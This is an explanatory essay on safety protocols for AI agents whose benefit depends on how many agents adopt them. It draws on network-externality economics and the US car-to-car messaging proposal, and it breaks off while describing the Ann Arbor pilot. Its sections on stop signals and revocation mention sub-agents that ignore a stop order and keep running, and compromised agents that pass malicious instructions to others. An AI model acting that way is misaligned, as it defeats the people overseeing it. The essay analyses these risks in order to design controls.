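# Safety protocols that only work if every AI agent adopts them

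## What does it mean for a safety protocol to depend on everyone adopting it?

A coordination-dependent protocol is a set of rules whose safety benefit to one user depends on how many others follow them. For example, a car that broadcasts its position and speed by radio prevents no crashes if no other car on the road has a receiver. Engineers have built or proposed similar protocols for AI agents, which increasingly deal with tools, companies and other agents that their own operators do not control. An agent might sign its messages so that others can check who runs it, or pass on a warning that an attacker controls another agent, but the first agent to adopt either measure gains almost nothing from it.

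Safety protocols differ greatly in how much adoption they need. Most of those that researchers have proposed for AI agents don't, despite what people often say, need every agent to adopt them.

### Agents, protocols and standards

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, with tools or with other systems, to carry out a task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, bases its definition on a loop in which the system plans how to make progress, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. In the agents that now attract most attention, a large language model does the planning, while ordinary software turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. Self-driving cars run a similar but much narrower loop. An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent, which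 may belong to a different organisation.

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) defines a protocol as a standardised set of rules for the format and exchange of data between systems. A standard is in principle a specification that also has official or general acceptance, but the line is blurry in practice because many protocols become standards simply through use. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes agent protocols as explicit machine-readable contracts that fix how an agent discovers a service, calls it, delegates work and obtains permission.

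The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. It gives every tool the same request format, so developers do not have to write a separate connection for each pairing of agent and tool. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets agents find other agents and delegate tasks to them.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists both among the protocols that agents from different organisations increasingly depend on to deal with each other. It says that the effectiveness of agent protocols depends on industry-wide adoption, so competing companies and countries have a common interest in standardising them. Bucknall and colleagues go further in explaining why secure internet protocols spread slowly. They say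 the benefit to each actor can be negligible unless all the others implement the protocol too. Adoption across an industry and adoption by every actor are different requirements, and which one applies depends on how the benefit grows with adoption.

### Seat belts and tracing apps

A seat belt is a unilateral safeguard, meaning that it protects its user whether or not anyone else uses one. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits which files and network connections the agent can reach. An operator who sets one up gets the full benefit immediately.

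Many governments offered contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic. Phones that run the app exchange short-range radio signals, and when a user tests positive, the app warns other users who were recently nearby. Barrat, Cattuto and colleagues (2021) point out in *Effect of manual and digital contact tracing on COVID-19 outbreaks* that both the infected person and the contact need to have installed the app. Someone who is the only user in town therefore gets no benefit from it, however well it works.

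### Pairwise benefit

The tracing app is a pairwise protocol, one that works in a meeting only if both parties use it. The adoption share, p, is the fraction of people, cars or agents that use the protocol. If meetings are random, both parties are adopters in p² of them. That is 1% of meetings when p is 0.1, 25% when p is 0.5 and 81% when p is 0.9. Coverage grows faster as adoption rises, so going from 10% to 20% adoption adds three percentage points of coverage, while going from 80% to 90% adds seventeen.

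Coverage is higher for an individual adopter. Someone who already has the app is covered in a share p of their own meetings, or 10% when p is 0.1.

Barrat and colleagues tested whether the square law holds when people do not meet at random, as in real social life. They used records of who had been near whom among more than 700 university students over four weeks, and among about 200 office workers over several days, to simulate outbreaks with different shares of app users. The reduction in the size of the epidemic grew roughly with the square of adoption in both groups and in a simplified mathematical model. They found no level of adoption below which the app was useless. The contact records predate the pandemic, so the exact sizes of the effect deserve some caution, but the roughly squared relationship looks solid.

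The p² rule assumes that adopters are scattered through the population, an assumption that matters more for agents than for students. If adopters deal mainly with one another, for instance because one large company runs the agents on both sides of most transactions, coverage rises above p². If they deal only with one another, coverage equals p.

### Threshold benefit

In a threshold case, a protocol has little effect until adoption reaches a certain share, and then it has a large one. Tracing apps gained a reputation for working this way. *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development* reviews several of the estimates behind that reputation. In one model, based on British data, the app suppressed the epidemic once 56% of the population used it. In a Dutch model, control required 40%. According to another study, 30% could be enough if infections were spreading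 only moderately fast.

These figures are compatible with Barrat and colleagues' findings because they measure something different. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* plots the growth rate of an epidemic against app uptake and marks the line where growth is zero. Each additional user lowers the growth rate a little, with no jump anywhere, and at some level of uptake the epidemic switches from growing to shrinking. The outcome therefore has a threshold even though the benefit increases gradually. If the benefit had a threshold at 56%, 20% adoption would be wasted effort, but the Dutch study found that an app with 20% adoption already did better than manual tracing.

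Some thresholds are sharper. A group that has settled on one way of doing things may ignore a small minority that does otherwise and then switch when the minority grows large enough. *Indirect tipping* (2026), a study of how such shifts could happen in populations of AI agents, notes that estimates of the critical share vary widely. (Critical mass, the share above which joining pays for the next user, is a separate matter: it concerns whether people join, and a protocol can have one without having a threshold in its benefit.)

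### Weakest-link benefit

Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) describes shared goods whose total amount equals the smallest contribution anyone makes. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer systems and illustrates it with a city wall of uneven height. Attackers climb over at the lowest point, so adding bricks anywhere else doesn't help.

In Varian's model, two participants choose efforts x₁ and x₂, and the system works with probability P(min(x₁, x₂)). Participant i gains vᵢ if the system works and bears a cost of cᵢ per unit of effort. Since only the smaller effort counts, neither participant has a reason to exert more effort than the other. The best effort level they can sustain is the one preferred by the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Varian shows that when participants' costs differ, such systems become less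 reliable as they grow, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a high cost of effort. When participants are identical, the size of the group doesn't affect the effort they choose.

Full compliance still becomes less likely as the number of agents grows, because people and machines make mistakes. Suppose each of n agents complies 99% of the time, independently of the others. All of them comply with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 agents and 0.004% for 1,000. To have a 99% chance that all 100 comply, each would have to comply about 99.99% of the time. Real agents are unlikely to be fully independent, since many run the same model or software and would fail together. That makes full compliance more likely than the formula implies, but it also means that a single fault can make many agents fail at once.

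Only weakest-link protocols strictly require every agent to adopt them. At 90% adoption, a pairwise protocol still covers the 81% of random meetings in which both agents have adopted it, and a threshold protocol needs no more adopters once it reaches its threshold.

### Where proposed agent protocols fall

With **signed identity**, an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its messages, and the receiver checks it. This looks pairwise, because it works only if the sender signs and the receiver checks. But an impostor can leave the signature off, so much of the protection comes from refusing unsigned messages. If only 10% of agents signed, a receiver that did this would turn away 90% of its counterparts. Signatures can identify honest agents at low adoption, but in practice they can shut out dishonest ones only above a threshold, when enough agents sign that receivers can refuse unsigned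 messages without turning away too many counterparts.

A system for warning about compromised agents can help even at low adoption, because a single report is enough. Suppose ten agents notice another agent behaving suspiciously. If 10% of agents have adopted the system, the chance that at least one of the ten can send a warning is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The warning protects only the agents that receive it, which are again 10% of the total. Stopping the attack from spreading requires higher adoption. If each compromised agent would otherwise compromise three more at random, and agents on the system are safe, then each one compromises 3(1 − p) others on average, where p is the share of agents on the system. The attack dies out only if that number is below one, which requires p to be above two-thirds. These numbers are invented, but as with the tracing apps, the benefit grows gradually with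 adoption, while the spread dies out only above a threshold.

Two agents that want the same thing at the same moment, such as a stretch of road or a database record, need to agree on a rule for who yields. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the term miscoordination for failures between agents that have the same goal, and lists norms and conventions among the possible remedies.

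If a share p of agents adopts a yielding rule, both parties follow it in p² of random meetings and only one does in 2p(1 − p), a share that peaks at 50% when half the agents have adopted. In these mixed meetings, the rule can be worse than having no rule if the adopter proceeds in the belief that the other party will give way. Suppose that, compared with having no rule, a meeting between two adopters brings a gain g and a mixed meeting brings a loss h. The net effect is p²g − 2p(1 − p)h, which is positive only when p is greater than 2h/(g + 2h). If g and h are equal, more than two-thirds of agents must adopt the rule before it does more good than harm. Designers can lower this threshold by having adopters stay cautious until they know that the other party follows the rule, which moves both h and the threshold towards zero.

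Passing a stop signal down a chain of delegation comes closest to a true weakest-link problem, in which a single failure defeats the whole protocol. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for agents, repeats an earlier observation that stopping an agent may require action on each of its sub-agents. Suppose the signal has to pass through five agents in turn, and each independently passes it on with probability p. It gets through all five with probability p⁵, which is 59% when p is 0.9 and 3% when p is 0.5. If the chain breaks, the agents above the break still stop, but the agents furthest from the person who gave the order keep running.

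Several proposals try to mitigate this. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes that the control software mark every delegation below the withdrawn one as invalid, notify the agents still running, and report any it cannot reach. The chain can still break, but these reports show where. If the whole process exceeds a declared time limit, a human takes over.

*Law at the Speed of AI* relies on credentials, the digital passes that an agent uses to get into other systems. Revoking the original pass cancels every pass derived from it, so the stop does not depend entirely on the agent's cooperation. A sub-agent that ignores the signal can no longer get into the bank or the database. This approach seems more promising because it relies on the services that check passes rather than on every agent in the chain. However, it does not stop a sub-agent that already has all the access it needs.

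Revocation is also harder when a delegation chain crosses organisations. A revocation that covers only the issuing company's agents misses sub-agents elsewhere, but one that covers every agent downstream can halt an agent that is also working legitimately for someone else. *VERA* (2026), a proposed revocation system, would stop only those agents that have no other valid line of authority once the delegation is withdrawn.

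These calculations take p as given, but who sets it depends on where the agents operate. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can order full adoption, and even a weakest-link protocol is feasible if the agents are reliable enough. Where several organisations share a platform, they can make the protocol a condition of entry. On the open internet, no central authority can require adoption, so p results from many separate decisions by operators, each weighing the drawbacks of adopting against a benefit that depends on what the others do.

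## When does adoption take off, and when does it stall?

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how people's adoption decisions depend on one another, mostly for telephones, computers and other products that become more useful as more people own them. They use the term network externality for a benefit that one adopter gives the others without being paid for it. Because of this benefit, the same protocol at the same cost can end up being used by nearly everyone or by nobody.

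### One operator's choice

Suppose that each operator runs one agent and that agents meet at random. Adopting the protocol costs c and brings a benefit of bp, where p is the share of operators that have adopted and b is the benefit when everyone else has. An adopter's net gain is therefore bp − c, and an operator that stays out gains nothing. A benefit proportional to p suits a protocol that works between pairs of agents, and Bucknall and colleagues describe the network effects of both internet and agent protocols this way. Let b be 10 and c be 3, in any unit of money per year.

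If nobody has adopted the protocol, the first adopter pays 3 and gets nothing, so nobody adopts it. If everybody has adopted it, each operator gains 7 and has no reason to leave. Both situations are stable because small departures from them correct themselves. If 10% of operators tried the protocol, each would lose 2 a year and drop it. If 10% abandoned a universal protocol, they would each give up 6 a year and come back. The critical mass is p = c/b, which is 0.3 here. Above it, each operator that joins increases the gain from joining for the next one.

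Averaged over all operators, including those that stay out, the total gain is p(bp − c), or bp² − cp.

| Adoption share | Next adopter's own gain | Society's gain from that adoption | Total gain per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 7 | 17 | 7 |

The total is negative everywhere between zero and 0.3, so a rollout that stops at 20% leaves the population worse off than no rollout. The adopters have paid for equipment that seldom meets its counterpart. (Any harm from mixed meetings, where only one side follows the rule, would come on top.)

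When adoption is at p = 0.2, the next operator to adopt would get a benefit of 2 at a cost of 3, losing 1. But its adoption would also make the protocol slightly more useful to every existing adopter, and those small gains add up to another 2. Society would therefore gain 1 overall, even though the operator is right to refuse on its own account. This is the standard case for a subsidy or a mandate. A subsidy of just over 1 would be enough to persuade that operator to adopt, and the sponsor could withdraw it once adoption had passed 0.3.

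Below p = 0.15 the case is weaker, because one more adoption, taken by itself, is a loss even for society as a whole. A sponsor that starts from zero has to be willing to keep going despite these losses. A mandate that covers only new equipment has the same problem, because adoption climbs slowly through the loss-making range. If adoption climbs at a steady rate, the later gains don't make up for the early losses until it reaches 45%.

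Anything that makes the protocol useful to a lone adopter also helps. If it brings a benefit, a, regardless of what others do, the critical mass falls to (c − a)/b. With a = 1 that is 20%, and with a = 3 no critical mass is needed. So a safety feature bundled with something operators want anyway can spread where the feature alone would not.

### Operators who value the protocol differently

If all operators are identical, either all of them adopt or none do, which is too simple. In 1974, Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the US telephone monopoly, studied how a company could launch a service such as video calling, using a model that allowed people to differ. *Jeffrey Rohlfs’ 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) reprints his paper with a guide to its mathematics.

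In Rohlfs's main example, each person would value a service at some amount between 0 and 100 if everybody used it, and these amounts are spread evenly across the population. A person will pay up to that amount multiplied by the share of the population that subscribes. If the keenest share p subscribes, the least keen subscriber's amount is 100(1 − p), so that person will pay up to 100p(1 − p). This equals a price of 16 when p is 0.2 or 0.8. The critical mass is 20%, and once adoption passes it, growth continues until adoption reaches 80%.

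The remaining fifth never join voluntarily, because even with 80% subscribing, the service is worth less than 16 to each of them. Reaching 80% is a good result for a pairwise protocol, but a weakest-link protocol would still fail after such a successful launch because it needs every agent to adopt it.

If the price rises above 25, no level of adoption can last. If everybody subscribed, up to three-quarters of them would be willing to pay more than 25, but the others would leave. Their departure would make the service less valuable to those who remained, so some of them would leave too, and this would continue until nobody was left.

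Rohlfs considered two ways to get past the critical mass. A seller can give the service free to a chosen group for a limited time, but demand shrinks back to zero if the group is too small, so he warned that "half measures are worse than useless." Or the seller can start with a low price and raise it as membership grows. Suppose the price is always 20 times the adoption share. Everyone with a value above 20 then finds the service worth its price at every stage, so nobody who joins has a reason to leave later. The price reaches 16 when adoption reaches 80%.

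The sponsor of an agent protocol can't set a single price for adoption, because most of the cost is engineering work inside each adopting company. It could do that work for early adopters, much like offering a low introductory price. But it would have to guess how the protocol's value varies across operators, and Schmalensee calls the assumption that a seller knows this "extremely unrealistic".

### Starting inside a group

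Rohlfs doubted that contact is uniform, since most people communicate mainly with a few others. The same is probably true of agents. Suppose a fraction r of an adopter's contacts are certain to be adopters, and the rest are a random draw from the population. The adopter's gain is then b[r + (1 − r)p] − c. If nobody else has adopted, this is br − c, which is zero when r = c/b. In the example, an operator with 30% of its contacts inside an adopting group breaks even when nobody else has adopted, and one with 40% gains 1 a year. A smaller r still lowers the critical mass, which falls from 30% to 12.5% when r is 0.2.

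This favours starting within one company or sector. A company that runs many agents can have them all adopt the protocol on the same day, so every contact between them is between adopters. A sector such as banking can come close to this if its members deal mostly with one another and already have a body that sets common rules. If the same number of early adopters were spread thinly across the economy, each would lose by adopting.

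Rohlfs used the term self-sufficient set for a group in which each member wants the service if all the others have it. The smallest such set is two people. He thought such pairs explained much of the telephone's early success, when it was entirely a private-line service. Larger sets are harder to assemble, and he warned that getting even six to eight people to agree on a joint purchase might be quite difficult. Schmalensee sees the same logic in Facebook, which launched university by university, among students who mainly wanted to reach each other, and overtook MySpace, which had been larger.

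But a protocol can also get stuck inside its first groups. Suppose 20% of operators belong to groups with r = 0.5 and the rest have no group. Each member gains 3 and stays, but an outsider who joined would lose 1, so adoption remains at 20%. Rohlfs showed that k groups with no contact with each other can have up to 2ᵏ stable outcomes (1,024 for ten groups), depending on which groups get past their own critical mass.

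The safety benefit of adoption also depends on where the danger comes from. A bank can solve the coordination problem for internal traffic by having its agents sign every internal message, but this gives little protection if impostors come from outside the bank.

### Expectations, and firms that prefer to be incompatible

Subscribers in Rohlfs's model look only at how many people currently belong. That made sense for customers who rented their telephones and could stop at any time, but someone who buys lasting equipment has to predict how many others will buy it.

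In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) focus on buyers' expectations. In their model, several firms sell similar products, and buyers must choose before they know how large each firm's network will be. A product is worth its stand-alone value, which varies between buyers, plus a network value, which is the same for everyone and rises with the expected number of users. Katz and Shapiro consider only outcomes in which these expectations turn out to be correct.

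When all the products work together, only one market outcome is possible. When they don't, the same costs and tastes can lead to several. The firms may share the market equally or unequally, or one firm may take all of it simply because buyers expected it to and were willing to pay more for its product. One-firm outcomes are more likely when a product is worth little on its own and the network effect is strong. Safety protocols that depend on coordination fit that description closely, so early beliefs about which protocol will win could matter more than the quality of its design.

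In Katz and Shapiro's model, full compatibility always increases total sales, but it evens out market shares, so the largest firm's profits may fall. They found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society overall, while small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

Firms can make their products compatible through a common standard or an adapter. Every firm that would share a standard has to agree to it, so any of them can veto it. Suppose a standard would raise a small firm's profit by 10 and reduce a large firm's by 4. The large firm will block it unless the small firm can pay it between 4 and 10. Such payments make useful standards more likely, but firms may still adopt too few because customers keep part of the benefit. A single firm can build an adapter without the others' agreement.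 In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software made for IBM's.

These results come from a single-period model in which compatibility adds a fixed cost but no per-unit cost. Katz and Shapiro thought it too early to draw policy conclusions from it. But the conflict between large and small firms doesn't depend much on the model's assumptions about timing and costs.

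Schmalensee doubts that expectations and lock-in matter as much where people can easily reverse their choices. He kept two video-calling programs on his computer and had no reason to care which would become more popular. Agent operators can often support several protocols at once, too. This works for protocols that connect agents, but less well for signed identity, where much of the protection comes from refusing unsigned messages.

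### Excess inertia

A group shows excess inertia when it keeps an old technology even though its members would collectively gain by switching. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) showed that rational firms can't get stuck this way if they all want the new technology and all know that the others do too. The last firm to decide will switch if the others have. The firm before it can foresee this, so it will also switch if the earlier firms have, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm.

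Uncertainty about what the others want breaks the chain. Suppose two firms would each gain 2 if both switched, and a firm that switched alone would lose 5. Each is willing, but thinks there is a 40% chance that the other prefers the old technology and won't follow. Going first is then worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5, or −0.8. Both firms wait for the other to start, and the switch that both want never happens. (The numbers are invented, but the waiting is Farrell and Saloner's result.)

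If firms can state their preferences before deciding, two that both want to switch will discover that they agree and switch together. Farrell and Saloner found that when preferences differ, communication can make a joint switch less likely, because a firm that learns the other is reluctant may not make the move that would have led the other to follow. A standards committee or a public pledge should therefore help most where operators privately want to switch, and less where some of them would lose from the change.

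Existing users also create inertia. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studied a gradual transition, in which early adopters of the new standard bear a disproportionate share of the temporary losses from incompatibility. Suppose an old protocol is worth 7 times its share of users and a better one 10 times its share. If 80% of users are on the old protocol, a newcomer gets 5.6 from joining them and 2 from joining the rest. Newcomers who look only at current shares will choose the old protocol until about 41% of users are on the better one.

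A group may also switch to a new standard when it should not, because newcomers who choose it don't count the loss to the users left stranded on the old one. Farrell and Saloner called this excess momentum. They also showed that a temporary price cut on the old technology can keep a new one out permanently, because the users gained during the cut make the old network more attractive afterwards.

Older agent protocols are often insecure. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a secure protocol introduced late has to compete with insecure ones already in wide use. People used to a cheaper, insecure protocol may refuse to pay for security they would have bought had it been the only option.

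### Rival standards and converters

Adoption is even harder to start when there are two new standards that don't work together. With b = 10 and c = 3, suppose adopters divide equally between standards A and B. Each adopter can then use the protocol with only half of all adopters, and gains 10 × p/2 − 3. The critical mass doubles from 30% to 60%, and even under universal adoption each operator gains 2 instead of 7.

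Buyers who expect one of two competing standards to win have a good reason to wait. Suppose adopting either standard costs 3, each is equally likely to win, and the winner will be clear in a year. A buyer who waits pays 3, while one who buys now has a 50% chance of having to pay again, for an expected cost of 4.5. Buying now makes sense only if the first year's benefit is worth more than 1.5, but that benefit depends on other people buying now, and they face the same calculation. Carmakers faced this choice between two radio standards, DSRC and C-V2X.

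A converter translates between standards A and B. If it preserves a fraction k of the benefit, a user of A gains 10(p_A + k·p_B) − 3, where p_A and p_B are the shares using each standard. A perfect converter (k = 1) brings the combined critical mass back to 30%. If k = 0.5 and users are split evenly between the standards, the critical mass is 40%.

Converters also prolong the split between standards. Suppose 70% of operators use A and 30% use B. Without a converter, an operator stays with B only if they value it at least 4 more than A. With a converter at k = 0.5, a preference worth 2 is enough. The converter gives everyone some compatibility but halves the pressure to settle on one standard. If every operator adopts a standard and they split evenly, each gains 4.5 with the converter, compared with 7 if all used the same one.

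For safety features, k can be much lower than it looks. A converter that rewrites a message into another format may deliver its content perfectly, but the sender's signature covers the original text and won't match the rewritten one. The receiver loses the protection of checking the sender and has to trust the converter instead.

### Precautions that other people's carelessness undermines

In the models so far, a lone adopter gains nothing. Many real precautions protect the agent that takes them, but less so when others are careless. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) analyses this using airlines that decide whether to screen the bags they check in. A bomb may reach an airline's plane in a bag it checked in itself or in one transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta and transferred at Frankfurt and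 London, where nobody inspected it.

Let p′ be the probability that an airline without screening suffers an explosion from a bag it checked in itself, and let q be the probability that an airline without screening passes a bomb to the other airline. An explosion costs L and screening costs c. Screening eliminates the risk from bags an airline checks in itself but not from bags transferred to it. An airline that suffers two explosions still loses only L.

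If the other airline screens, an airline that also screens pays c and avoids an expected loss of p′L, so it screens when c < p′L. If the other airline doesn't screen, an airline that screens pays c and still faces an expected loss of qL, while one that doesn't screen faces an expected loss of p′L + (1 − p′)qL. Screening is then worthwhile only when c < p′(1 − q)L. This condition is stricter because a bag from the other airline may cause the loss anyway, in which case the money spent on screening was wasted.

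In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example, p′ is 0.2, q is 0.1, L is 1,000 and c is 185. The expected costs follow, with airline 1's first.

| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 screens** | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| **Airline 1 does not** | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

If airline 2 screens, airline 1 does too, because paying 185 for screening is better than an expected loss of 200. If airline 2 does not screen, airline 1 doesn't either, because its expected cost is 280 without screening and 285 with it. So either both screen or neither does, and each is 95 better off when both do. Both outcomes are stable for any screening cost between 180 and 200. Below 180, each airline screens whatever the other does, and above 200 neither does.

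The model shows tipping once there are more airlines. Suppose there are ten, and each unscreened airline is equally likely to pass a bomb to any of the other nine. If m of the others do not screen, screening pays when c < p′L(1 − q/9)ᵐ. With the same numbers, screening pays at costs up to about 181 when none of the others screens and 187 when three of them do. At a cost of 185, the first airline to screen loses about 4, the second about 2 and the third almost nothing. The fourth and every later airline gains. Persuading three airlines is therefore enough to bring in all ten, and each ends up more than 90 better off than when nobody screened.

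*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for tipping when agents differ, and for cascades in which each agent that invests leads the next to invest. In a more general version of the model, Heal and Kunreuther showed that the smallest group able to tip the rest is also the cheapest to persuade. A sponsor with a limited budget should therefore look for that group instead of offering every agent a small incentive.

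How far this carries over to agents depends on how the harm spreads. A bag can blow up only one aircraft, so each extra airline dilutes the risk to the others. A compromised agent can send its malicious instructions to every agent it deals with. If each unprotected agent contaminates each of the others with probability q, the limit becomes p′L(1 − q)ᵐ, where m is the number of unprotected agents among the others. The limit is 180 when m is one and about 77 when m is nine. At a cost of 185, nine of the ten agents must now invest before the last one wants to. With 50 unprotected agents the limit falls to about 1, and hardly any precaution is worth its cost. Kunreuther and Heal expected the same in computer networks, with the incentive to invest approaching zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

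The problem can disappear if either of two assumptions doesn't hold. The first is that an airline can't inspect transferred bags, although the Israeli airline El Al did. An agent that can check everything it receives can protect itself without waiting for others. The second assumption is that only one disaster counts. If losses add up, as they would with many small thefts, an agent's own precaution saves it p′L whatever the others do. Careless agents still harm their neighbours, but they no longer reduce their neighbours' incentive to take precautions.

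### When owners and large buyers solve the problem

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis think the theory predicts far more failure than markets produce. *Network Externality: An Uncommon Tragedy* (1994) distinguishes a network effect, which is any benefit from having more users, from a network externality, which exists only if nobody takes that benefit into account. Somebody often does take it into account. A network's owner can charge more as the network grows, so the owner has reason to subsidise early users and recover the money later. A large buyer considers the benefits of having its own staff on the same network. And if a group is stuck with a bad standard, anyone who can organise the switch to a better one can keep part of the gain.

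This objection can be strong. With the numbers from the start of this section, a company that runs a share s of all agents and switches them together gains 10s − 3 per agent, even if nobody follows. It therefore benefits from switching alone if it runs more than 30% of agents. If other operators have already switched 20% of all agents, a company with just over 10% will join willingly, although an operator with a single agent would still refuse. Brock and Abate (2014), in *NHTSA’s Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, made a similar point against the proposed US mandate for car-to-car messages.

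*Network Externalities, Complementarities, and Invitations to Enter* (Economides, 1995) shows that a firm with exclusive rights to a technology gains by licensing it to competitors for free if the network effect is strong enough. The firm gains because its competitors' customers make its own product more valuable.

The interests of a standard's owner still differ from society's. According to *Inefficient Standard Adoption* (Clements, 2004), the owner can't capture all the benefits to future users, so it generally promotes the standard by the wrong amount. Katz and Shapiro found a related gap even when firms could pay each other freely.

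So the objection holds when one party owns the protocol and can charge for it, or when a few operators run most of the agents and can bargain with one another. It is weaker for an open protocol that anyone can use for free, unless the sponsor earns enough from related products to cover the early losses. It is weakest when a safety feature protects people outside the network, such as a company's customers when another operator's agent deceives the company's agents. These customers neither use the protocol nor take part in bargaining over it, and even an operator with half of all agents has little commercial reason to consider their losses unless it faces legal liability or damage to its reputation.

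## Why did the United States try to require car-to-car safety messages?

In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for cars sold in the US, proposed that every new car carry a radio that sends the car's position and movements to nearby cars. Engineers call this vehicle-to-vehicle communication, or V2V. The agency wanted to require the radios because the first buyers would pay for them and gain almost nothing until many other drivers had one. The formal proposal, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), would have created safety standard No. 150.

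### From message to warning

Suppose a driver wants to turn left at a junction. A truck on the far side, waiting to make its own left turn, hides the lane beside it. A car is approaching in that lane at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second. Both cars have vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication.

The approaching car broadcasts a basic safety message ten times a second. The message gives the car's position, speed, heading, acceleration and size, how sharply it is turning, whether it is in a forward or reverse gear, and the angle of its steering wheel. It also includes the car's path over roughly the last 300 metres and a prediction of where it will go next. Extra flags mark events such as hard braking or an airbag going off.

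Every car has to send its position, speed and time in the same units and with the same accuracy, or the receiving car can't rely on the numbers. NHTSA would have required position to within 1.5 metres (half the width of a lane), speed to within 1 kilometre per hour and time to within a thousandth of a second. All cars would have used the same radio channel, and each would have varied its timing slightly so that they didn't all transmit at once.

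The signal had to reach at least 300 metres in every direction, with fewer than 10% of data packets lost. At 20 metres per second, the approaching car takes 15 seconds to cover that distance and moves 2 metres between messages. The agency chose 300 metres for a harder case, in which a driver pulls out to overtake and meets an oncoming car. If both cars are travelling at 60 mph, they cover the 300 metres between them in about 5.6 seconds.

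Software in the turning car works out from the two cars' movements that their paths are about to cross, and warns the driver not to turn. NHTSA called this left turn assist. Early versions started only when the driver used the turn signal, which many drivers don't do in a dedicated turn lane. A second program, intersection movement assist, warned of cars coming from the side. Neither would brake the car, because satellite positioning seemed accurate enough for a warning but not for taking control.

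### Deciding whether to believe a message

A false message could make a driver brake for no reason, and a driver who gets many false warnings will start to ignore the real ones. The proposal therefore had each car sign its messages.

The sending car reduces the message and its time of sending to a short number called a hash, then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a digital signature. It sends the message with the signature and a certificate, which contains the matching public key, the dates when the certificate is valid, and the signature of the authority that issued it. The receiving car calculates the hash again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. It also checks that the certificate is in date, that its issuer traces back to the system's top authority, and that it is not on a list of revoked certificates.

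If each car had one permanent certificate, anyone with a few receivers could follow a car around town. Under the proposal, each car would instead get 20 new certificates a week and switch between them every five minutes. Messages would not include the owner's name or the vehicle identification number.

A valid signature shows that a message came from an approved radio, but the contents can still be wrong. The Automotive Safety Council, an industry group, pointed out that an attacker could feed false sensor data into a genuine radio, which would sign and send it. If cars ever steered themselves using such messages, one might swerve off the road to avoid a car that did not exist.

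NHTSA's main defence was misbehaviour reporting. A car that received an implausible message would run further checks and then send a central authority an encrypted report containing the message, the time and the place. The authority would compare reports from many cars. If it decided that a radio was faulty or malicious, it would add that radio to the revocation list, and other cars would ignore it.

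Much of this was unfinished. Nobody yet had data on what misbehaviour in a V2V network would look like, so researchers had not worked out how cars should detect it. The draft rule had placeholders for the signing and misbehaviour reporting requirements, and NHTSA asked for comments on dropping either requirement.

The mandate also depended on a service to issue the certificates. No such service existed yet, and the agency did not plan to fund or run one. When it asked in 2014 who might, it received 21 replies, and about 11 respondents were interested in running some or all of the service. The others commonly said that the federal government should take the lead and should protect participating companies from liability.

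### What radio adds to cameras and radar

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) need a clear line of sight, which the truck blocks in the left-turn example. The V2V signal can get around the truck. It also covers all directions, while the longest-range car radar of the time reached about 200 metres within a beam only 18 degrees wide. The car ahead can transmit that its driver has pressed the brake pedal or turned the wheel, which a camera-based system can only infer from what the car does next. Snow and low sun do not affect the radio signal the way they affect cameras.

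But V2V can't detect anything that has no radio, such as a pedestrian, a fallen tree or an older car. It also needs satellite positioning, which is unreliable in tunnels and between tall buildings, where on-board sensors still work well. NHTSA regarded V2V and on-board sensors as complementary.

The agency estimated that US police recorded 5.5 million crashes a year between 2010 and 2013, with about 33,000 deaths. The proposed rule could address the roughly 3.4 million crashes, or 62%, that involved only cars and other light vehicles hitting one another. But these accounted for only 7,325 deaths, or 22%. Many of the other deaths happened in crashes that no message could have prevented, such as when a single car left the road.

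NHTSA counted benefits only from left turn assist and intersection movement assist, because existing sensors already helped with rear-end and lane-change crashes. These two programs targeted about 1.07 million crashes a year, which killed about 2,500 people. This was a fair way to estimate the benefits, since it credited car-to-car messages only with safety help that other equipment could not provide.

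### The Ann Arbor pilot

In 1999, the Federal Communications Commission, which allocates most US radio frequencies, set aside the band between 5.850 and 5.925 gigahertz for road safety. Engineers developed a radio standard for it called DSRC, which is related to Wi-Fi. In the mid-2000s, NHTSA and a research partnership of carmakers began studying how to use DSRC for crash warnings.

The largest test took place in Ann Arbor, Michigan, from August 2012 to February 2014. The US Department of Transportation sponsored it, and the University of Michigan put DSRC equipment in about 2,800 cars, trucks and buses. Some vehicles had fully built-in systems, and others had devices added later. The simplest devices only transmitted, so they could trigger warnings in other vehicles but gave none to their own drivers.

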